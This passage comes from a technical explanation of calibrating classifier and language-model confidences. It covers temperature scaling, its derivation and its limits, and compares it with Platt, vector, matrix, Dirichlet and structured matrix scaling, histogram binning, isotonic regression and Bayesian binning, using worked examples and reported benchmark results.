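|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

A T above 1 lowers the confidence, which approaches 1/K as T grows, and a T below 1 raises it toward 1. Class 1 has the highest probability in every row because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order. Temperature scaling therefore cannot change a prediction or the classifier's accuracy.

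To see how the data determine T, suppose a two-class network gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and is right 80% of the time. The NLL is lowest when the corrected confidence is 0.80. The logit of 0.95 is 2.94 and the logit of 0.80 is 1.39, so T is 2.94/1.39, or 2.12.

When a classifier gives more than one level of confidence, the best T is a compromise between them. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the classifier was right on 85% of the 60 answers with confidence 0.95 and on 65% of the 40 with confidence 0.75. If there are two classes, the best T is 1.71, which changes the confidences to 0.849 and 0.655 and cuts the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.10 to 0.003. In the altered version, the classifier is right on 85% of both groups, so the 0.95 needs to fall and the 0.75 needs to rise. The best T is then about 1.40, which lowers both, to 0.89 and 0.69. This improves the first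 group but makes the second worse, and the ECE falls only to 0.09. A single temperature works well only when the network is overconfident at every level or underconfident at every level.

### Finding the temperature

The mathematics is simpler in terms of β = 1/T, the number that multiplies the logits. Let $z_{ik}$ be the logit of class k for example i, and $y_i$ the true class. The NLL on the calibration set is

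$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log\sum_{k} e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i y_i}\Bigr]$$

Mattei and Loureiro derive its first two derivatives:

$$L'(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_i[z] - z_{i y_i}\bigr), \qquad L''(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Var}_i(z)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_i[z]$ and $\operatorname{Var}_i(z)$ are the mean and variance of example i's logits, with each class weighted by its corrected probability. Variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in β and any local minimum is a global minimum. The loss is not generally convex in T, but it has its minimum at the corresponding value of T. Bisection is enough to find the minimum. It tries a value of β, moves up if the slope is negative and down if it is positive, and repeats. Guo and colleagues used a faster method that took about ten steps and a fraction of a second.

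Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of this one-parameter model for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used it to test forecasts of binary outcomes. His null hypothesis was β = 1, which holds for calibrated forecasts. An estimate below 1 means the forecasts vary too much, which is overconfidence, and an estimate above 1 means they vary too little. Medical researchers still use versions of this test.

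### What the fitted temperature equalises

At the minimum the slope is zero, so the average logit of the true class equals the average logit that the corrected probabilities predict. An equivalent condition uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

Entropy is also the average NLL a model would have if its probabilities were correct. At the best T, the NLL on the calibration set equals the average entropy. In the example with 80% accuracy, both are 0.500. Before the correction, the network's entropy was 0.199 and its NLL was 0.640.

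This is an example of moment matching, in which a parameter is chosen to make a predicted average agree with an observed one. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) uses a different average, choosing the T at which average confidence equals accuracy. The choice between this method and minimizing NLL hardly mattered on eight image classifiers, where the temperatures differed by at most 0.14 and the ECEs by at most half a percentage point. The NLL temperatures ranged from 1.07 to 2.14, so every network was overconfident. The paper also constructs artificial problems on which matching the accuracy works clearly better.

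Mattei and Loureiro prove that a prediction's entropy always rises with T unless all the logits are equal. In the example with logits 4, 2 and 1, it rises from 0.52 at T = 1 to 0.91 at T = 2, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. They also cite a known result that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the temperature-scaled one is the closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

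Guo and colleagues also derive the formula from an optimization problem. They look for the probabilities with the highest entropy over the calibration set, requiring that the average logit expected under those probabilities equal the average logit of the true classes. The solution is softmax with the logits divided by a constant.

### When the calibration set contains no errors

If the network classifies every calibration example correctly, the true class always has the largest logit, so lowering T always lowers the loss. The best T is then zero, and every corrected confidence is 1.

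This would be right for a network that never makes mistakes, but more likely the calibration set is too small to include one. A classifier with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of getting 20 examples all right. Temperature scaling would then make an overconfident network even more confident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence. They also mention that *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of Laplace smoothing to keep estimated probabilities away from 0 and 1.

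A single misclassified example keeps the fitted T above zero. T is finite only if the true class's logit exceeds the mean of all the classes' logits, on average across examples. A useful classifier normally meets this condition, but one that is no better than guessing may not. In that case the best T is infinite, which gives every class the same probability.

### Probabilities are enough

Temperature scaling does not need the logits if the probabilities of all the classes are available. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum gives the same result. To prove this, write S for the sum of the exponentials in the original softmax, so that $p_k = e^{z_k}/S$. Then

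$$\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}\,/\,S^{1/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}\,/\,S^{1/T}} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The factor $S^{1/T}$ is the same for every class, so it cancels. In the example, the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. For T = 2, their square roots are 0.919, 0.338 and 0.205. Dividing these by their sum, 1.462, gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, as before. Log-probabilities differ from the logits only by the constant log S, so a program can also apply softmax to log-probabilities divided by T, which is how Berta and colleagues define the method.

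With three or more classes, an input's confidence after temperature scaling depends on both its top-class probability and how the other classes share the rest. Suppose one input has probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another has 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. At T = 2 their confidences become 0.52 and 0.47, which reverses their order. Temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC slightly when there are more than two classes. With two classes, the top probability determines the other one, so a single temperature preserves the order of inputs by confidence.

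### The only linear map that preserves every prediction

Temperature scaling multiplies every logit by the same number. A more general linear map would replace the logits z by Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants, so that each corrected logit could depend on all the original ones. Mattei and Loureiro prove that this extra freedom is useless if the map must leave the top class unchanged for every possible z. Their proof chooses a few simple inputs and uses the fact that classes tied for first place must stay tied:

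1. Set all logits to 0. All classes tie, so all entries of b must be equal.
2. Give three classes i, j and k the logit 1 and the rest 0. Rows i and k of W must then have the same total over columns i, j and k. Next, give only i and k the logit 1. The two rows must have the same total over columns i and k. Subtracting shows that rows i and k have the same entry in column j. Hence all entries of column j except the diagonal one are equal. Call their common value $\alpha_j$.
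3. Set all logits to 1. All rows must have the same total, so each diagonal entry exceeds its column's $\alpha_j$ by the same amount, β.
4. Give only one class the logit 1. It must stay on top, so β is positive.

The map therefore multiplies z by β and then adds the same number to every logit. This addition doesn't change the softmax output, so the map is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 1/β. (With only two classes, step 3 is enough to give W this form.) The same result holds for maps that are linear in the log-probabilities.

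A more flexible map must either risk changing some predictions or be nonlinear. One nonlinear option is to let T vary with the input.

### Results on images and documents

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on six image datasets and four document classification tasks. The images included birds, cars, house numbers and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the documents were news articles and film reviews. Calibration sets ranged from 872 reviews to 25,000 images. The researchers measured ECE with 15 bins of equal width on 19 combinations of network and dataset. These are seven of them:

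| Dataset | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% | 1.664 | 1.656 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.329 | 0.210 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 22.54% | 9.19% | 1.85% | 0.979 | 0.879 |
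| 20 News | 3-layer averaging network | 20.06% | 8.02% | 4.11% | 0.795 | 0.739 |
| Reuters | 3-layer averaging network | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.102 | 0.099 |

ECE fell in 18 of the 19 cases. The exception was Reuters, a set of news articles in eight categories, where the network was already well calibrated. ECE there rose by 0.06 percentage points, which is too small a change to mean much on 2,189 documents, and NLL improved slightly. On 20 News, ECE fell by only about half.

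In the comparison, temperature scaling gave lower ECE than most of the more flexible maps, which later sections describe. One of those maps had a separate multiplier for each class, but the fitted multipliers were nearly equal. Guo and colleagues concluded that these networks' miscalibration was close to one-dimensional.

Berta and colleagues describe a setting in which temperature scaling removes all of the calibration error without affecting discrimination. Two classes are equally common, and their features follow normal distributions with the same spread but different centres. A linear classifier with imperfectly learned weights computes a logit z. They show that the true probability of the positive class given z is σ(sz), where σ is the function that turns a logit into a probability and s is the same constant for all inputs. If the weights point at least roughly in the right direction,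 s is positive, and setting T = 1/s gives this probability.

This result no longer holds if the assumptions change slightly. In the setting of Bai and colleagues, where all the inputs follow a single normal distribution, the true frequency is an average of many such curves, and no single T corrects the classifier's confidence exactly. Mattei and Loureiro cite work showing that the best correction is usually nonlinear even in very simple cases. They consider it an open question why temperature scaling performs so well.

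Temperature scaling also removes the trade-off described in the last section, where longer training improved accuracy but worsened the probabilities. Berta and colleagues propose stopping training when the loss *after* temperature scaling is lowest. This estimates the part of the loss that no recalibration could remove, so overconfidence that T can fix later no longer affects when training stops. In their experiments on several architectures and types of data, this rule gave a lower final test loss than stopping when the ordinary loss was lowest.

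### One temperature for a language model

For multiple-choice and yes/no questions, temperature scaling can be applied directly to language models by treating the answer tokens as the classes. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) applies it to models that judge whether one variable directly causes another, using the logits of "Yes" and "No". Higher temperatures clearly lowered the ECE of Gemma-31B on several test problems, while Qwen2.5-72B was already well calibrated. AUROC barely changed, as expected with two classes.

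Language models differ from image classifiers in that people use one model for many tasks, and each task may need its own T. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured this on four open models trained on human preferences. They fitted T either on multiple-choice questions like those in the test or on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The ECEs on multiple-choice questions were:

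| Model | Uncorrected | T from Alpaca | T from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu (8B) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

With suitable calibration data, a single temperature gave an ECE below 0.06 in all four models. The temperature fitted on Alpaca made calibration worse than no correction in two of them. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) suggest that general text is a poor guide because only a small share of its tokens carry the answer or the facts, so a temperature fitted on all tokens mostly reflects the others.

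### Temperatures that depend on the input

T can also be computed from the input, and Mattei and Loureiro list several methods for classifiers that use a second neural network to do so. The predicted class still cannot change, because all the logits for one input share the same T. The order of confidences across inputs can change, even with two classes. If two answers both have a confidence of 0.84, a good method might leave one unchanged and reduce the other to 0.63. Because it uses information from the input that is not in the original confidence, such a method could improve discrimination, which a single temperature cannot do in a two-class problem.

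Thermometer, by Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, predicts one temperature for a whole task and needs no labelled examples of that task. It uses the model's features φ(x), the numbers from which the last layer computes the logits for a prompt x. A small network ψ turns the features of each prompt into a temperature, and the task's temperature is the average over N unlabelled prompts:

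$$T_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi(\phi(x_n))$$

The researchers train ψ on other tasks that do have labels. They minimise the NLL after scaling, with a mild penalty that favours temperatures near 1. To test the method, they trained ψ on 56 of the 57 MMLU subjects, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. The average ECEs for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B were:

| Method | Labels from the tested subject | ECE |
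|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 0.260 |
| One T fitted on the other 56 subjects | none | 0.119 |
| Thermometer | none | 0.078 |
| T fitted on the subject itself | all | 0.062 |

Thermometer lowered the error on all 57 subjects and performed almost as well as a temperature fitted with the subject's own labels. It did better than the fitted temperature when there were fewer than about 30 labelled examples. A ψ trained on the 7B model also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B versions. On 23 tasks from BIG-bench, a more varied benchmark, Thermometer performed about as well as a single T fitted on the other tasks, so its advantage depends on having similar tasks to learn from.

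For free-form answers, Shen and colleagues reduce the problem to two classes. The model writes an answer, then responds to a second prompt about whether that answer is correct, and Thermometer scales the logits of "Yes" and "No". On six question-answering datasets, this reduced the average ECE from 0.127 to 0.065. A single T fitted to other datasets reduced it to 0.071, so most of the improvement did not depend on adapting T to the task.

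Adaptive temperature scaling, the method of Xie and colleagues, computes a new temperature for every token. It leaves the language model itself unchanged and adds one layer that takes the model's last hidden state and outputs a number τ. The method then multiplies the logits by $e^{\tau}$, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature $T = e^{-\tau}$. The exponential keeps T positive.

The added layer trains on a different loss from the usual NLL. Where the model's top token is right, the loss is the NLL with weight 1 − α. Where it is wrong, the loss has weight α and pulls the probabilities toward an equal share for every token in the vocabulary. If a top token is right with probability a, and the probabilities are free to take any values, this loss is lowest when the token's probability is about

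$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,a}{(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,(1-a)}$$

With α = 0.5, which the researchers chose, this equals a, as calibration requires. With α = 0.6, a token that is right 80% of the time would get a probability of only 0.73. Using 0.6 gave a lower ECE than 0.5 on MMLU but did worse on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

Xie and colleagues fitted everything on instruction data unrelated to the tests. For free-form answers, they used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. Some of their ECEs were:

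| Model and test | No correction | Single T | Adaptive T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (7B), MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 Chat (7B), TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 Chat (13B), TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Qwen Chat (7B), TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |

The gains are large for the smaller Llama model and slight in the last two rows. For the 13B model on TriviaQA, the adaptive method had a slightly lower ECE than a single temperature but a worse Brier score (0.200 against 0.185). All of these comparisons put the single temperature at a disadvantage, because it was fitted to general instructions. When Shen and colleagues fitted a temperature to each MMLU subject's own labels, the same 7B model had an ECE of 0.062, although they averaged over subjects, whereas Xie and colleagues pooled all the questions. The adaptive method therefore seems most useful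 when there are no labelled data from the task.

It is less clear that temperatures should vary within a task. Shen and colleagues tried a version of Thermometer that kept a separate temperature for each question, and it did slightly but consistently worse than averaging the temperatures over the task. Averaging reduces the errors in the predicted temperatures. For a known task with a few hundred labelled examples, a single fitted T is simpler and probably just as good.

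Thermometer and adaptive temperature scaling use the model's hidden states, so only someone who runs the model can apply these methods. Ordinary temperature scaling needs only the probabilities of the possible answers, which an outside user can sometimes get from a commercial service.

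## Other calibration maps

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every confidence, so it works poorly when a classifier is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. Other calibration maps are more flexible. Platt, vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling fit a formula to the classifier's logits or probabilities. Histogram binning, isotonic regression and Bayesian binning instead base each corrected confidence on how often answers with similar confidence in the calibration set were right. The maps also differ in what they need from the classifier, which determines whether they can work with a language model that returns only text.

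### Platt scaling

Platt scaling takes one number z per example and fits two numbers, a slope a and an offset b:

$$q = \sigma(az + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

Platt scaling converts a score z into a probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))), with a and b chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the calibration set. John Platt devised it in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose raw scores are not probabilities. The score z can be the logit of one of two classes, in which case q is the corrected probability of that class, or any score attached to an answer, in which case q is the probability that the answer is right. With two classes, temperature scaling is the special case in which a is 1/T and b is 0, where T is the temperature.

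The offset solves a problem from the last section. A classifier gave 60 answers with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.75, and was right on 85% of each group. The best single temperature left an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09. If z is the logit of the confidence, Platt scaling fits a = 0 and b = 1.73, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.85 and reduces the ECE to 0.

If a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order and so leaves AUROC unchanged, but it can change the predicted class. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a class's probability drops from 0.60 to 0.48, so the classifier predicts the other class.

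The main weakness of Platt scaling is its fixed shape, which Naeini and Cooper (2016), in *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of linear trend estimation*, say rarely fits the true distribution of predictions. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, work out one case in which the shape is exactly right. Suppose the logits of each class follow a normal distribution, with means $m_1$ and $m_0$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_0$. Bayes' rule then gives the logit of the true probability:

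$$\left(\frac{1}{2s_0^2} - \frac{1}{2s_1^2}\right)z^2 + \left(\frac{m_1}{s_1^2} - \frac{m_0}{s_0^2}\right)z + \text{constant}$$

If the two standard deviations are equal, the $z^2$ term vanishes and Platt scaling is exact. Otherwise the correct map is quadratic. Berta and colleagues tested a quadratic version on 104 two-class datasets with seven kinds of model. It lowered the average test NLL by 0.0181, compared with 0.0154 for Platt scaling and 0.0142 for temperature scaling. The quadratic version was significantly better than every other method, while Platt scaling and temperature scaling were statistically tied. However, a quadratic map can give a higher logit a lower confidence. With $z - 0.1z^2$, a logit of 5 gives a corrected confidence of 0.92, but a logit of 7 gives only 0.89.

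Platt scaling should take logits as input where possible. If the input z is a probability p, no choice of a and b makes σ(ap + b) equal to p everywhere, so the map distorts even a perfectly calibrated classifier. A confidence of exactly 1 has an infinite logit, so developers have to cap it below 1 before converting it.

To limit overfitting on small calibration sets, Platt also replaced the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. With N right answers, the target for each is (N + 1)/(N + 2). If all 20 calibration answers are right, the corrected confidence is 0.95, whereas temperature scaling would make it 1.

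### Vector scaling

With K classes, vector scaling multiplies each class's logit $z_k$ by its own multiplier $v_k$, adds an offset $b_k$, and applies softmax to the results. It requires the logits of all the classes and fits 2K parameters. It can also change the predicted class. For example, with multipliers of 0.5 and 0.6 and zero offsets, logits of 2.0 and 1.9 become 1.0 and 1.14, so the prediction switches from the first class to the second.

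The extra freedom is useful when a network gives some classes too much probability and others too little. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, found that after temperature scaling, one CIFAR-10 network had nearly calibrated top-class confidences but systematic errors in opposite directions for two individual classes. Classwise ECE measures such errors by comparing predicted and observed frequencies separately for each class. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered classwise ECE only from 0.198 to 0.171, while vector scaling lowered it to 0.057.

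The benefit mostly disappears for top-class confidence. Guo and colleagues found that LeNet on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 1.15% after vector scaling, slightly worse than the 0.93% after temperature scaling.

### Why matrix scaling overfits

Matrix scaling computes softmax(Wz + b), where W is a K-by-K matrix. Each corrected logit can therefore depend on the original logits of all the classes. If a network often mistakes one bird species for another, a suitable entry in W can shift probability between the two. The cost is K(K + 1) fitted numbers. These are some of the ECEs that Guo and colleagues measured:

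| Dataset | Classes | Fitted numbers | Calibration examples | ECE uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-110) | 10 | 110 | 5,000 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
| 20 News | 20 | 420 | 2,259 | 8.02% | 4.11% | 9.10% |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-110) | 100 | 10,100 | 5,000 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
| Cars | 196 | 38,612 | 4,020 | 4.30% | 2.35% | 10.50% |
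| Birds | 200 | 40,200 | 2,897 | 9.19% | 1.85% | 21.13% |

On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling fits about two parameters per calibration image. Each class has 101 parameters, a row of W and an offset, but only about 50 images. The map can therefore classify nearly all the calibration images correctly by exploiting accidental patterns in their logits. Once it does, larger weights keep lowering the loss, which is also how large networks become overconfident during training. On the test images, error rose from 27.83% to 38.77% and NLL from 1.50 to 2.56. On ImageNet, where the map would have had about a million parameters, the fit did not converge.

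Later work showed that a map with tens of thousands of parameters does not always overfit a small calibration set. Guo and colleagues had concluded that any such map would, even with a penalty on large weights.

### Dirichlet calibration

Dirichlet calibration, introduced by Kull and colleagues, has the same form as matrix scaling but takes the logarithms of the class probabilities as input:

$$q = \text{softmax}(W \ln p + b)$$

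The method is named after the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of numbers that sum to 1. The derivation assumes that the probability vectors p for examples of true class j follow this distribution, with density proportional to $\prod_k p_k^{\alpha_{jk}-1}$. The logarithm of this product is a weighted sum of the $\ln p_k$. Adding the logarithm of class j's frequency and normalising over the classes gives the formula above. The fitted map can still work well when the data do not follow a Dirichlet distribution.

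Dirichlet calibration needs only probabilities, so it works with classifiers that have no logits, such as decision trees. In tests on 21 small datasets with 11 kinds of classifier, most of them not neural networks, it had the best average rank for NLL among six calibration methods.

Switching from logits to log-probabilities does not affect temperature scaling, but it can lose useful information in matrix scaling if the rows of W have different sums. The effect is small in practice. With the same kind of penalty, matrix scaling on logits had a lower NLL than Dirichlet calibration, which uses log-probabilities, on 11 of 14 networks, but the average improvement was under 1%.

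Both methods need the penalty to be usable with many classes. Kull and colleagues penalised the offsets and the off-diagonal entries of W, but not the diagonal, and chose the strength of the penalties by cross-validation. On a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100, this reduced the NLL of matrix scaling to 1.074, compared with 1.092 for temperature scaling and 1.694 without correction.

Setting all the off-diagonal entries to zero after fitting made almost no difference on 6 of the 14 networks, but it made the results significantly worse on the other 8. In a map for a network that reads house numbers, one such entry raised the probability of class 2 whenever class 8 had a high probability. The corrected network mistook class 2 for class 8 in 26 fewer cases.

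### Structured matrix scaling

Berta and colleagues released a version of matrix scaling in 2025, and presented it at a conference in 2026, that is meant to work without tuning. It first applies temperature scaling, so that the same penalties suit networks with large or small logits. It then fits a matrix that starts from the identity:

$$W = I + \text{diag}(v) + M$$

Here v adjusts the diagonal and M holds the off-diagonal entries. With n calibration examples, the method minimises

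$$\text{NLL} + \frac{K^\rho}{n^\tau}\bigl(\lambda_b \lVert b\rVert + \lambda_v \lVert v\rVert\bigr) + \frac{(K(K-1))^\rho}{n^\tau}\,\lambda_M \lVert M\rVert$$

where the double bars stand for a measure of size, such as the sum of squares. If ρ, τ and the three λ values are all 1, the penalty on M for 100 classes is 99 times as heavy as the one on v, and doubling the calibration set halves all the penalties. With few labels, b, v and M stay close to zero and the result is nearly the same as temperature scaling. More labels allow the map to treat classes differently and then to model confusions between them.

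The following changes in test NLL are for CIFAR-100 networks, and negative numbers are improvements:

| Network | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling, no penalty | Structured matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | −0.134 | −0.266 | +8.204 | −0.273 |
| ResNet-110 | −0.602 | −0.598 | +35.361 | −0.608 |
| Wide ResNet-32 | −0.858 | −0.851 | +25.516 | −0.869 |

The structured penalties remove the danger of matrix scaling, but with them it improves on temperature scaling by only about 0.01 on the two deep networks. Guo and colleagues' finding that one number corrects most of the miscalibration in such networks therefore still holds.

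Gains were clearer on tabular data. In 1,365 experiments on 65 datasets with three or more classes, structured matrix scaling lowered NLL by 0.0210 on average, compared with 0.0148 for temperature scaling. Matrix scaling without penalties raised NLL by 0.0642. The structured version was the only method significantly better than all the others.

In the same study, Dirichlet calibration raised the NLL of the ResNet-110 by 0.400, although Kull and colleagues had lowered it by about 0.6 using the same logits. The results probably differ because Berta and colleagues used a fixed default penalty to save time. The tuned matrix scaling of Kull and colleagues lowered NLL by 0.620, slightly more than the structured version did. The new method is thus mainly an advance in convenience, since it needs no search for penalties and fits about 70 times faster than Dirichlet calibration.

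### Histogram binning

Histogram binning sorts the calibration answers into bins by score and computes the share of right answers in each. A new answer gets the share of the bin it falls into. If bin m contains $R_m$ right and $W_m$ wrong answers, its corrected confidence is

$$q_m = \frac{R_m}{R_m + W_m}$$

Histogram binning replaces every confidence score in a bin with the constant that minimises the squared error within that bin. It can correct any pattern of overconfidence and underconfidence, as long as the bins are fine enough to show it.

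All answers in a bin get the same confidence, so the map discards any differences between their scores. Equal-count bins are therefore better when most scores are close to 1. Using more bins preserves more differences but leaves fewer labels in each. If a bin has 100 labels and a true accuracy of 80%, its observed accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proves tighter error guarantees for bins with more examples, but larger bins leave fewer distinct confidences. A bin can also, by chance, have a lower observed accuracy than the bin below it, in which case the map reverses the order of their answers.

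Kumar and colleagues reduce the noise by fitting a smooth map, such as Platt scaling, before binning. Each bin's output is the average of the smooth map's values in that bin, which varies less than the share of right answers. With 1,000 labels and 100 bins on ImageNet, this method's squared calibration error was nearly five times lower than histogram binning's. They advise trying both methods when there are few bins.

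### Why binning each class can change predictions

The usual way to correct the probabilities of all K classes is to fit one map per class. The map for class k uses the probability of k as its score, and its positive examples are those whose true class is k. The K outputs are then divided by their sum, as in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025). Because each map is fitted separately, this method can change which class has the highest probability.

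On ImageNet, histogram binning of this kind raised the error of a ResNet-152 from 22.31% to 48.1%. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Guo and colleagues had 25,000 calibration images for 1,000 classes, or about 25 per class. With 15 equal-count bins, each bin holds about 1,667 images. Even if the top bin for a class contains all 25 images of that class, its output is only 25/1,667, or 0.015. If the network gives a new image a probability of 0.70 for one class and 0.05 for another, both values are high for their classes. Both therefore fall in the top bin and become about 0.015, which removes the network's preference for the first class.

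Equal-width bins can instead contain too few images. For example, few images give a particular class a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, so that bin's output may depend on one or two images and be 0 or 1. *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning* (2020) also finds that ties between top classes reduce accuracy.

ECE fell from 5.48% to 4.36%, so it did not reveal the damage. On CIFAR-10, which has 500 calibration images per class, the error of a ResNet-110 rose only from 6.21% to 6.45%.

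The simplest way to avoid the problem is to bin only the confidence of the chosen class and label each answer right or wrong. *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) uses this version with 15 bins and notes that it leaves accuracy unchanged. This version also suits language models that give one answer with one score.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression chooses the bin boundaries from the data. It finds the corrected confidences with the smallest total squared error, on the condition that a higher score never gets a lower confidence. Lecture slides by SLDS LMU, a statistics and data science group in Munich, describe the standard procedure, called pool-adjacent-violators:

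1. Sort the answers by score and make each one its own block, with value 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Find two neighbouring blocks where the lower-scoring one has the higher value. Merge them and give the new block their average, weighted by size.
3. Repeat until the values never fall as the scores rise.

Here is the procedure on eight answers:

| Score | Label | After two merges | Final confidence |
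|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.61 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answers at 0.61 and 0.67 are in the wrong order, as are those at 0.80 and 0.88, so each pair merges to 0.50. The answer at 0.74 then has a higher value than the block above it, and merging them gives (1 + 0.50 + 0.50)/3, or 0.67. No violations remain. A program can use steps or straight lines for scores between those in the table.

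The example also shows how isotonic regression overfits. It assigned a confidence of 1 based on only two right answers at the highest scores, and a confidence of 0 based on a single wrong answer at the lowest. If a later answer with a score of 0.95 is wrong, its NLL is infinite. Isotonic regression had this problem in the two-class experiments of Berta and colleagues, where it improved the Brier score by 0.0025, more than temperature scaling did, but worsened NLL by 0.0909. Capping the outputs slightly below 1 and above 0 avoids the infinite penalties. According to *Probability calibration*, a guide from the widely used machine learning library scikit-learn, isotonic regression should match or beat Platt scaling once there are more than about 1,000 calibration examples.

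Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it creates ties, which can change AUROC. In the example, AUROC on the calibration set rises from 0.73 to 0.83. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, explain why AUROC cannot fall on that set. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of right answers above each threshold against the share of wrong ones, and isotonic regression is equivalent to filling in the dents in that curve. On new answers, AUROC can fall because some of the ties join answers that the original score ranked correctly.

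With one map per class, isotonic regression reduced accuracy far less than histogram binning did. Error on ImageNet rose only to 22.94%, probably because its adaptive boundaries can separate the few high probabilities of each class from the rest. But histogram binning had a lower top-class ECE in most of the tests by Guo and colleagues. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-110, its ECE was 2.66%, compared with 4.99% for isotonic regression.

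### Bayesian binning

Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ) divides the answers into bins in many different ways, computes the corrected confidence under each division, and takes a weighted average. Each division's weight is proportional to the probability of the calibration labels under it. The pycalib implementation, *BayesianBinningQuantiles*, uses equal-count bins and treats all divisions as equally likely beforehand.

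The weights have a simple formula if every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely in advance. A bin with R right and W wrong answers then contributes the factor

$$\frac{R!\,W!}{(R+W+1)!}$$

Suppose there are 20 answers, with 9 correct among the ten with higher scores and 5 correct among the ten with lower scores. The labels are 2.7 times as likely under two bins as under one, so two bins get a weight of 0.73 and one bin gets 0.27. For a high-scoring answer, the two-bin estimate is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83, and the one-bin estimate is (14 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 0.68. Their weighted average is 0.79. The same calculation gives 0.55 for a low-scoring answer. Histogram binning with two bins would have given 0.90 and 0.50, a large difference to infer from ten answers per bin.

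According to *A nonparametric Bayesian method of translating machine learning scores to probabilities*, BBQ reduces both the dependence on a fixed number of bins and the errors from small calibration sets. But histogram binning usually did better in the comparison by Guo and colleagues. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-110, BBQ had an ECE of 5.46%, about twice that of histogram binning. BBQ also took roughly 1,000 times as long to fit as temperature scaling, and applying it class by class on ImageNet raised the classification error to 47.6%.

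### What each map needs

Histogram binning and isotonic regression accept any ordered score, even one that isn't a probability. Isotonic regression uses only the order, so it gives the same result for scores from 1 to 10 as for their squares. Histogram binning doesn't need an order if the answers already come in groups. If a model labels its answers "certain", "likely" or "a guess", histogram binning can assign each label its observed accuracy. Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling require a logit or probability for every class.

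In the table below, the label counts are rough guides for a typical problem, and K is the number of classes.

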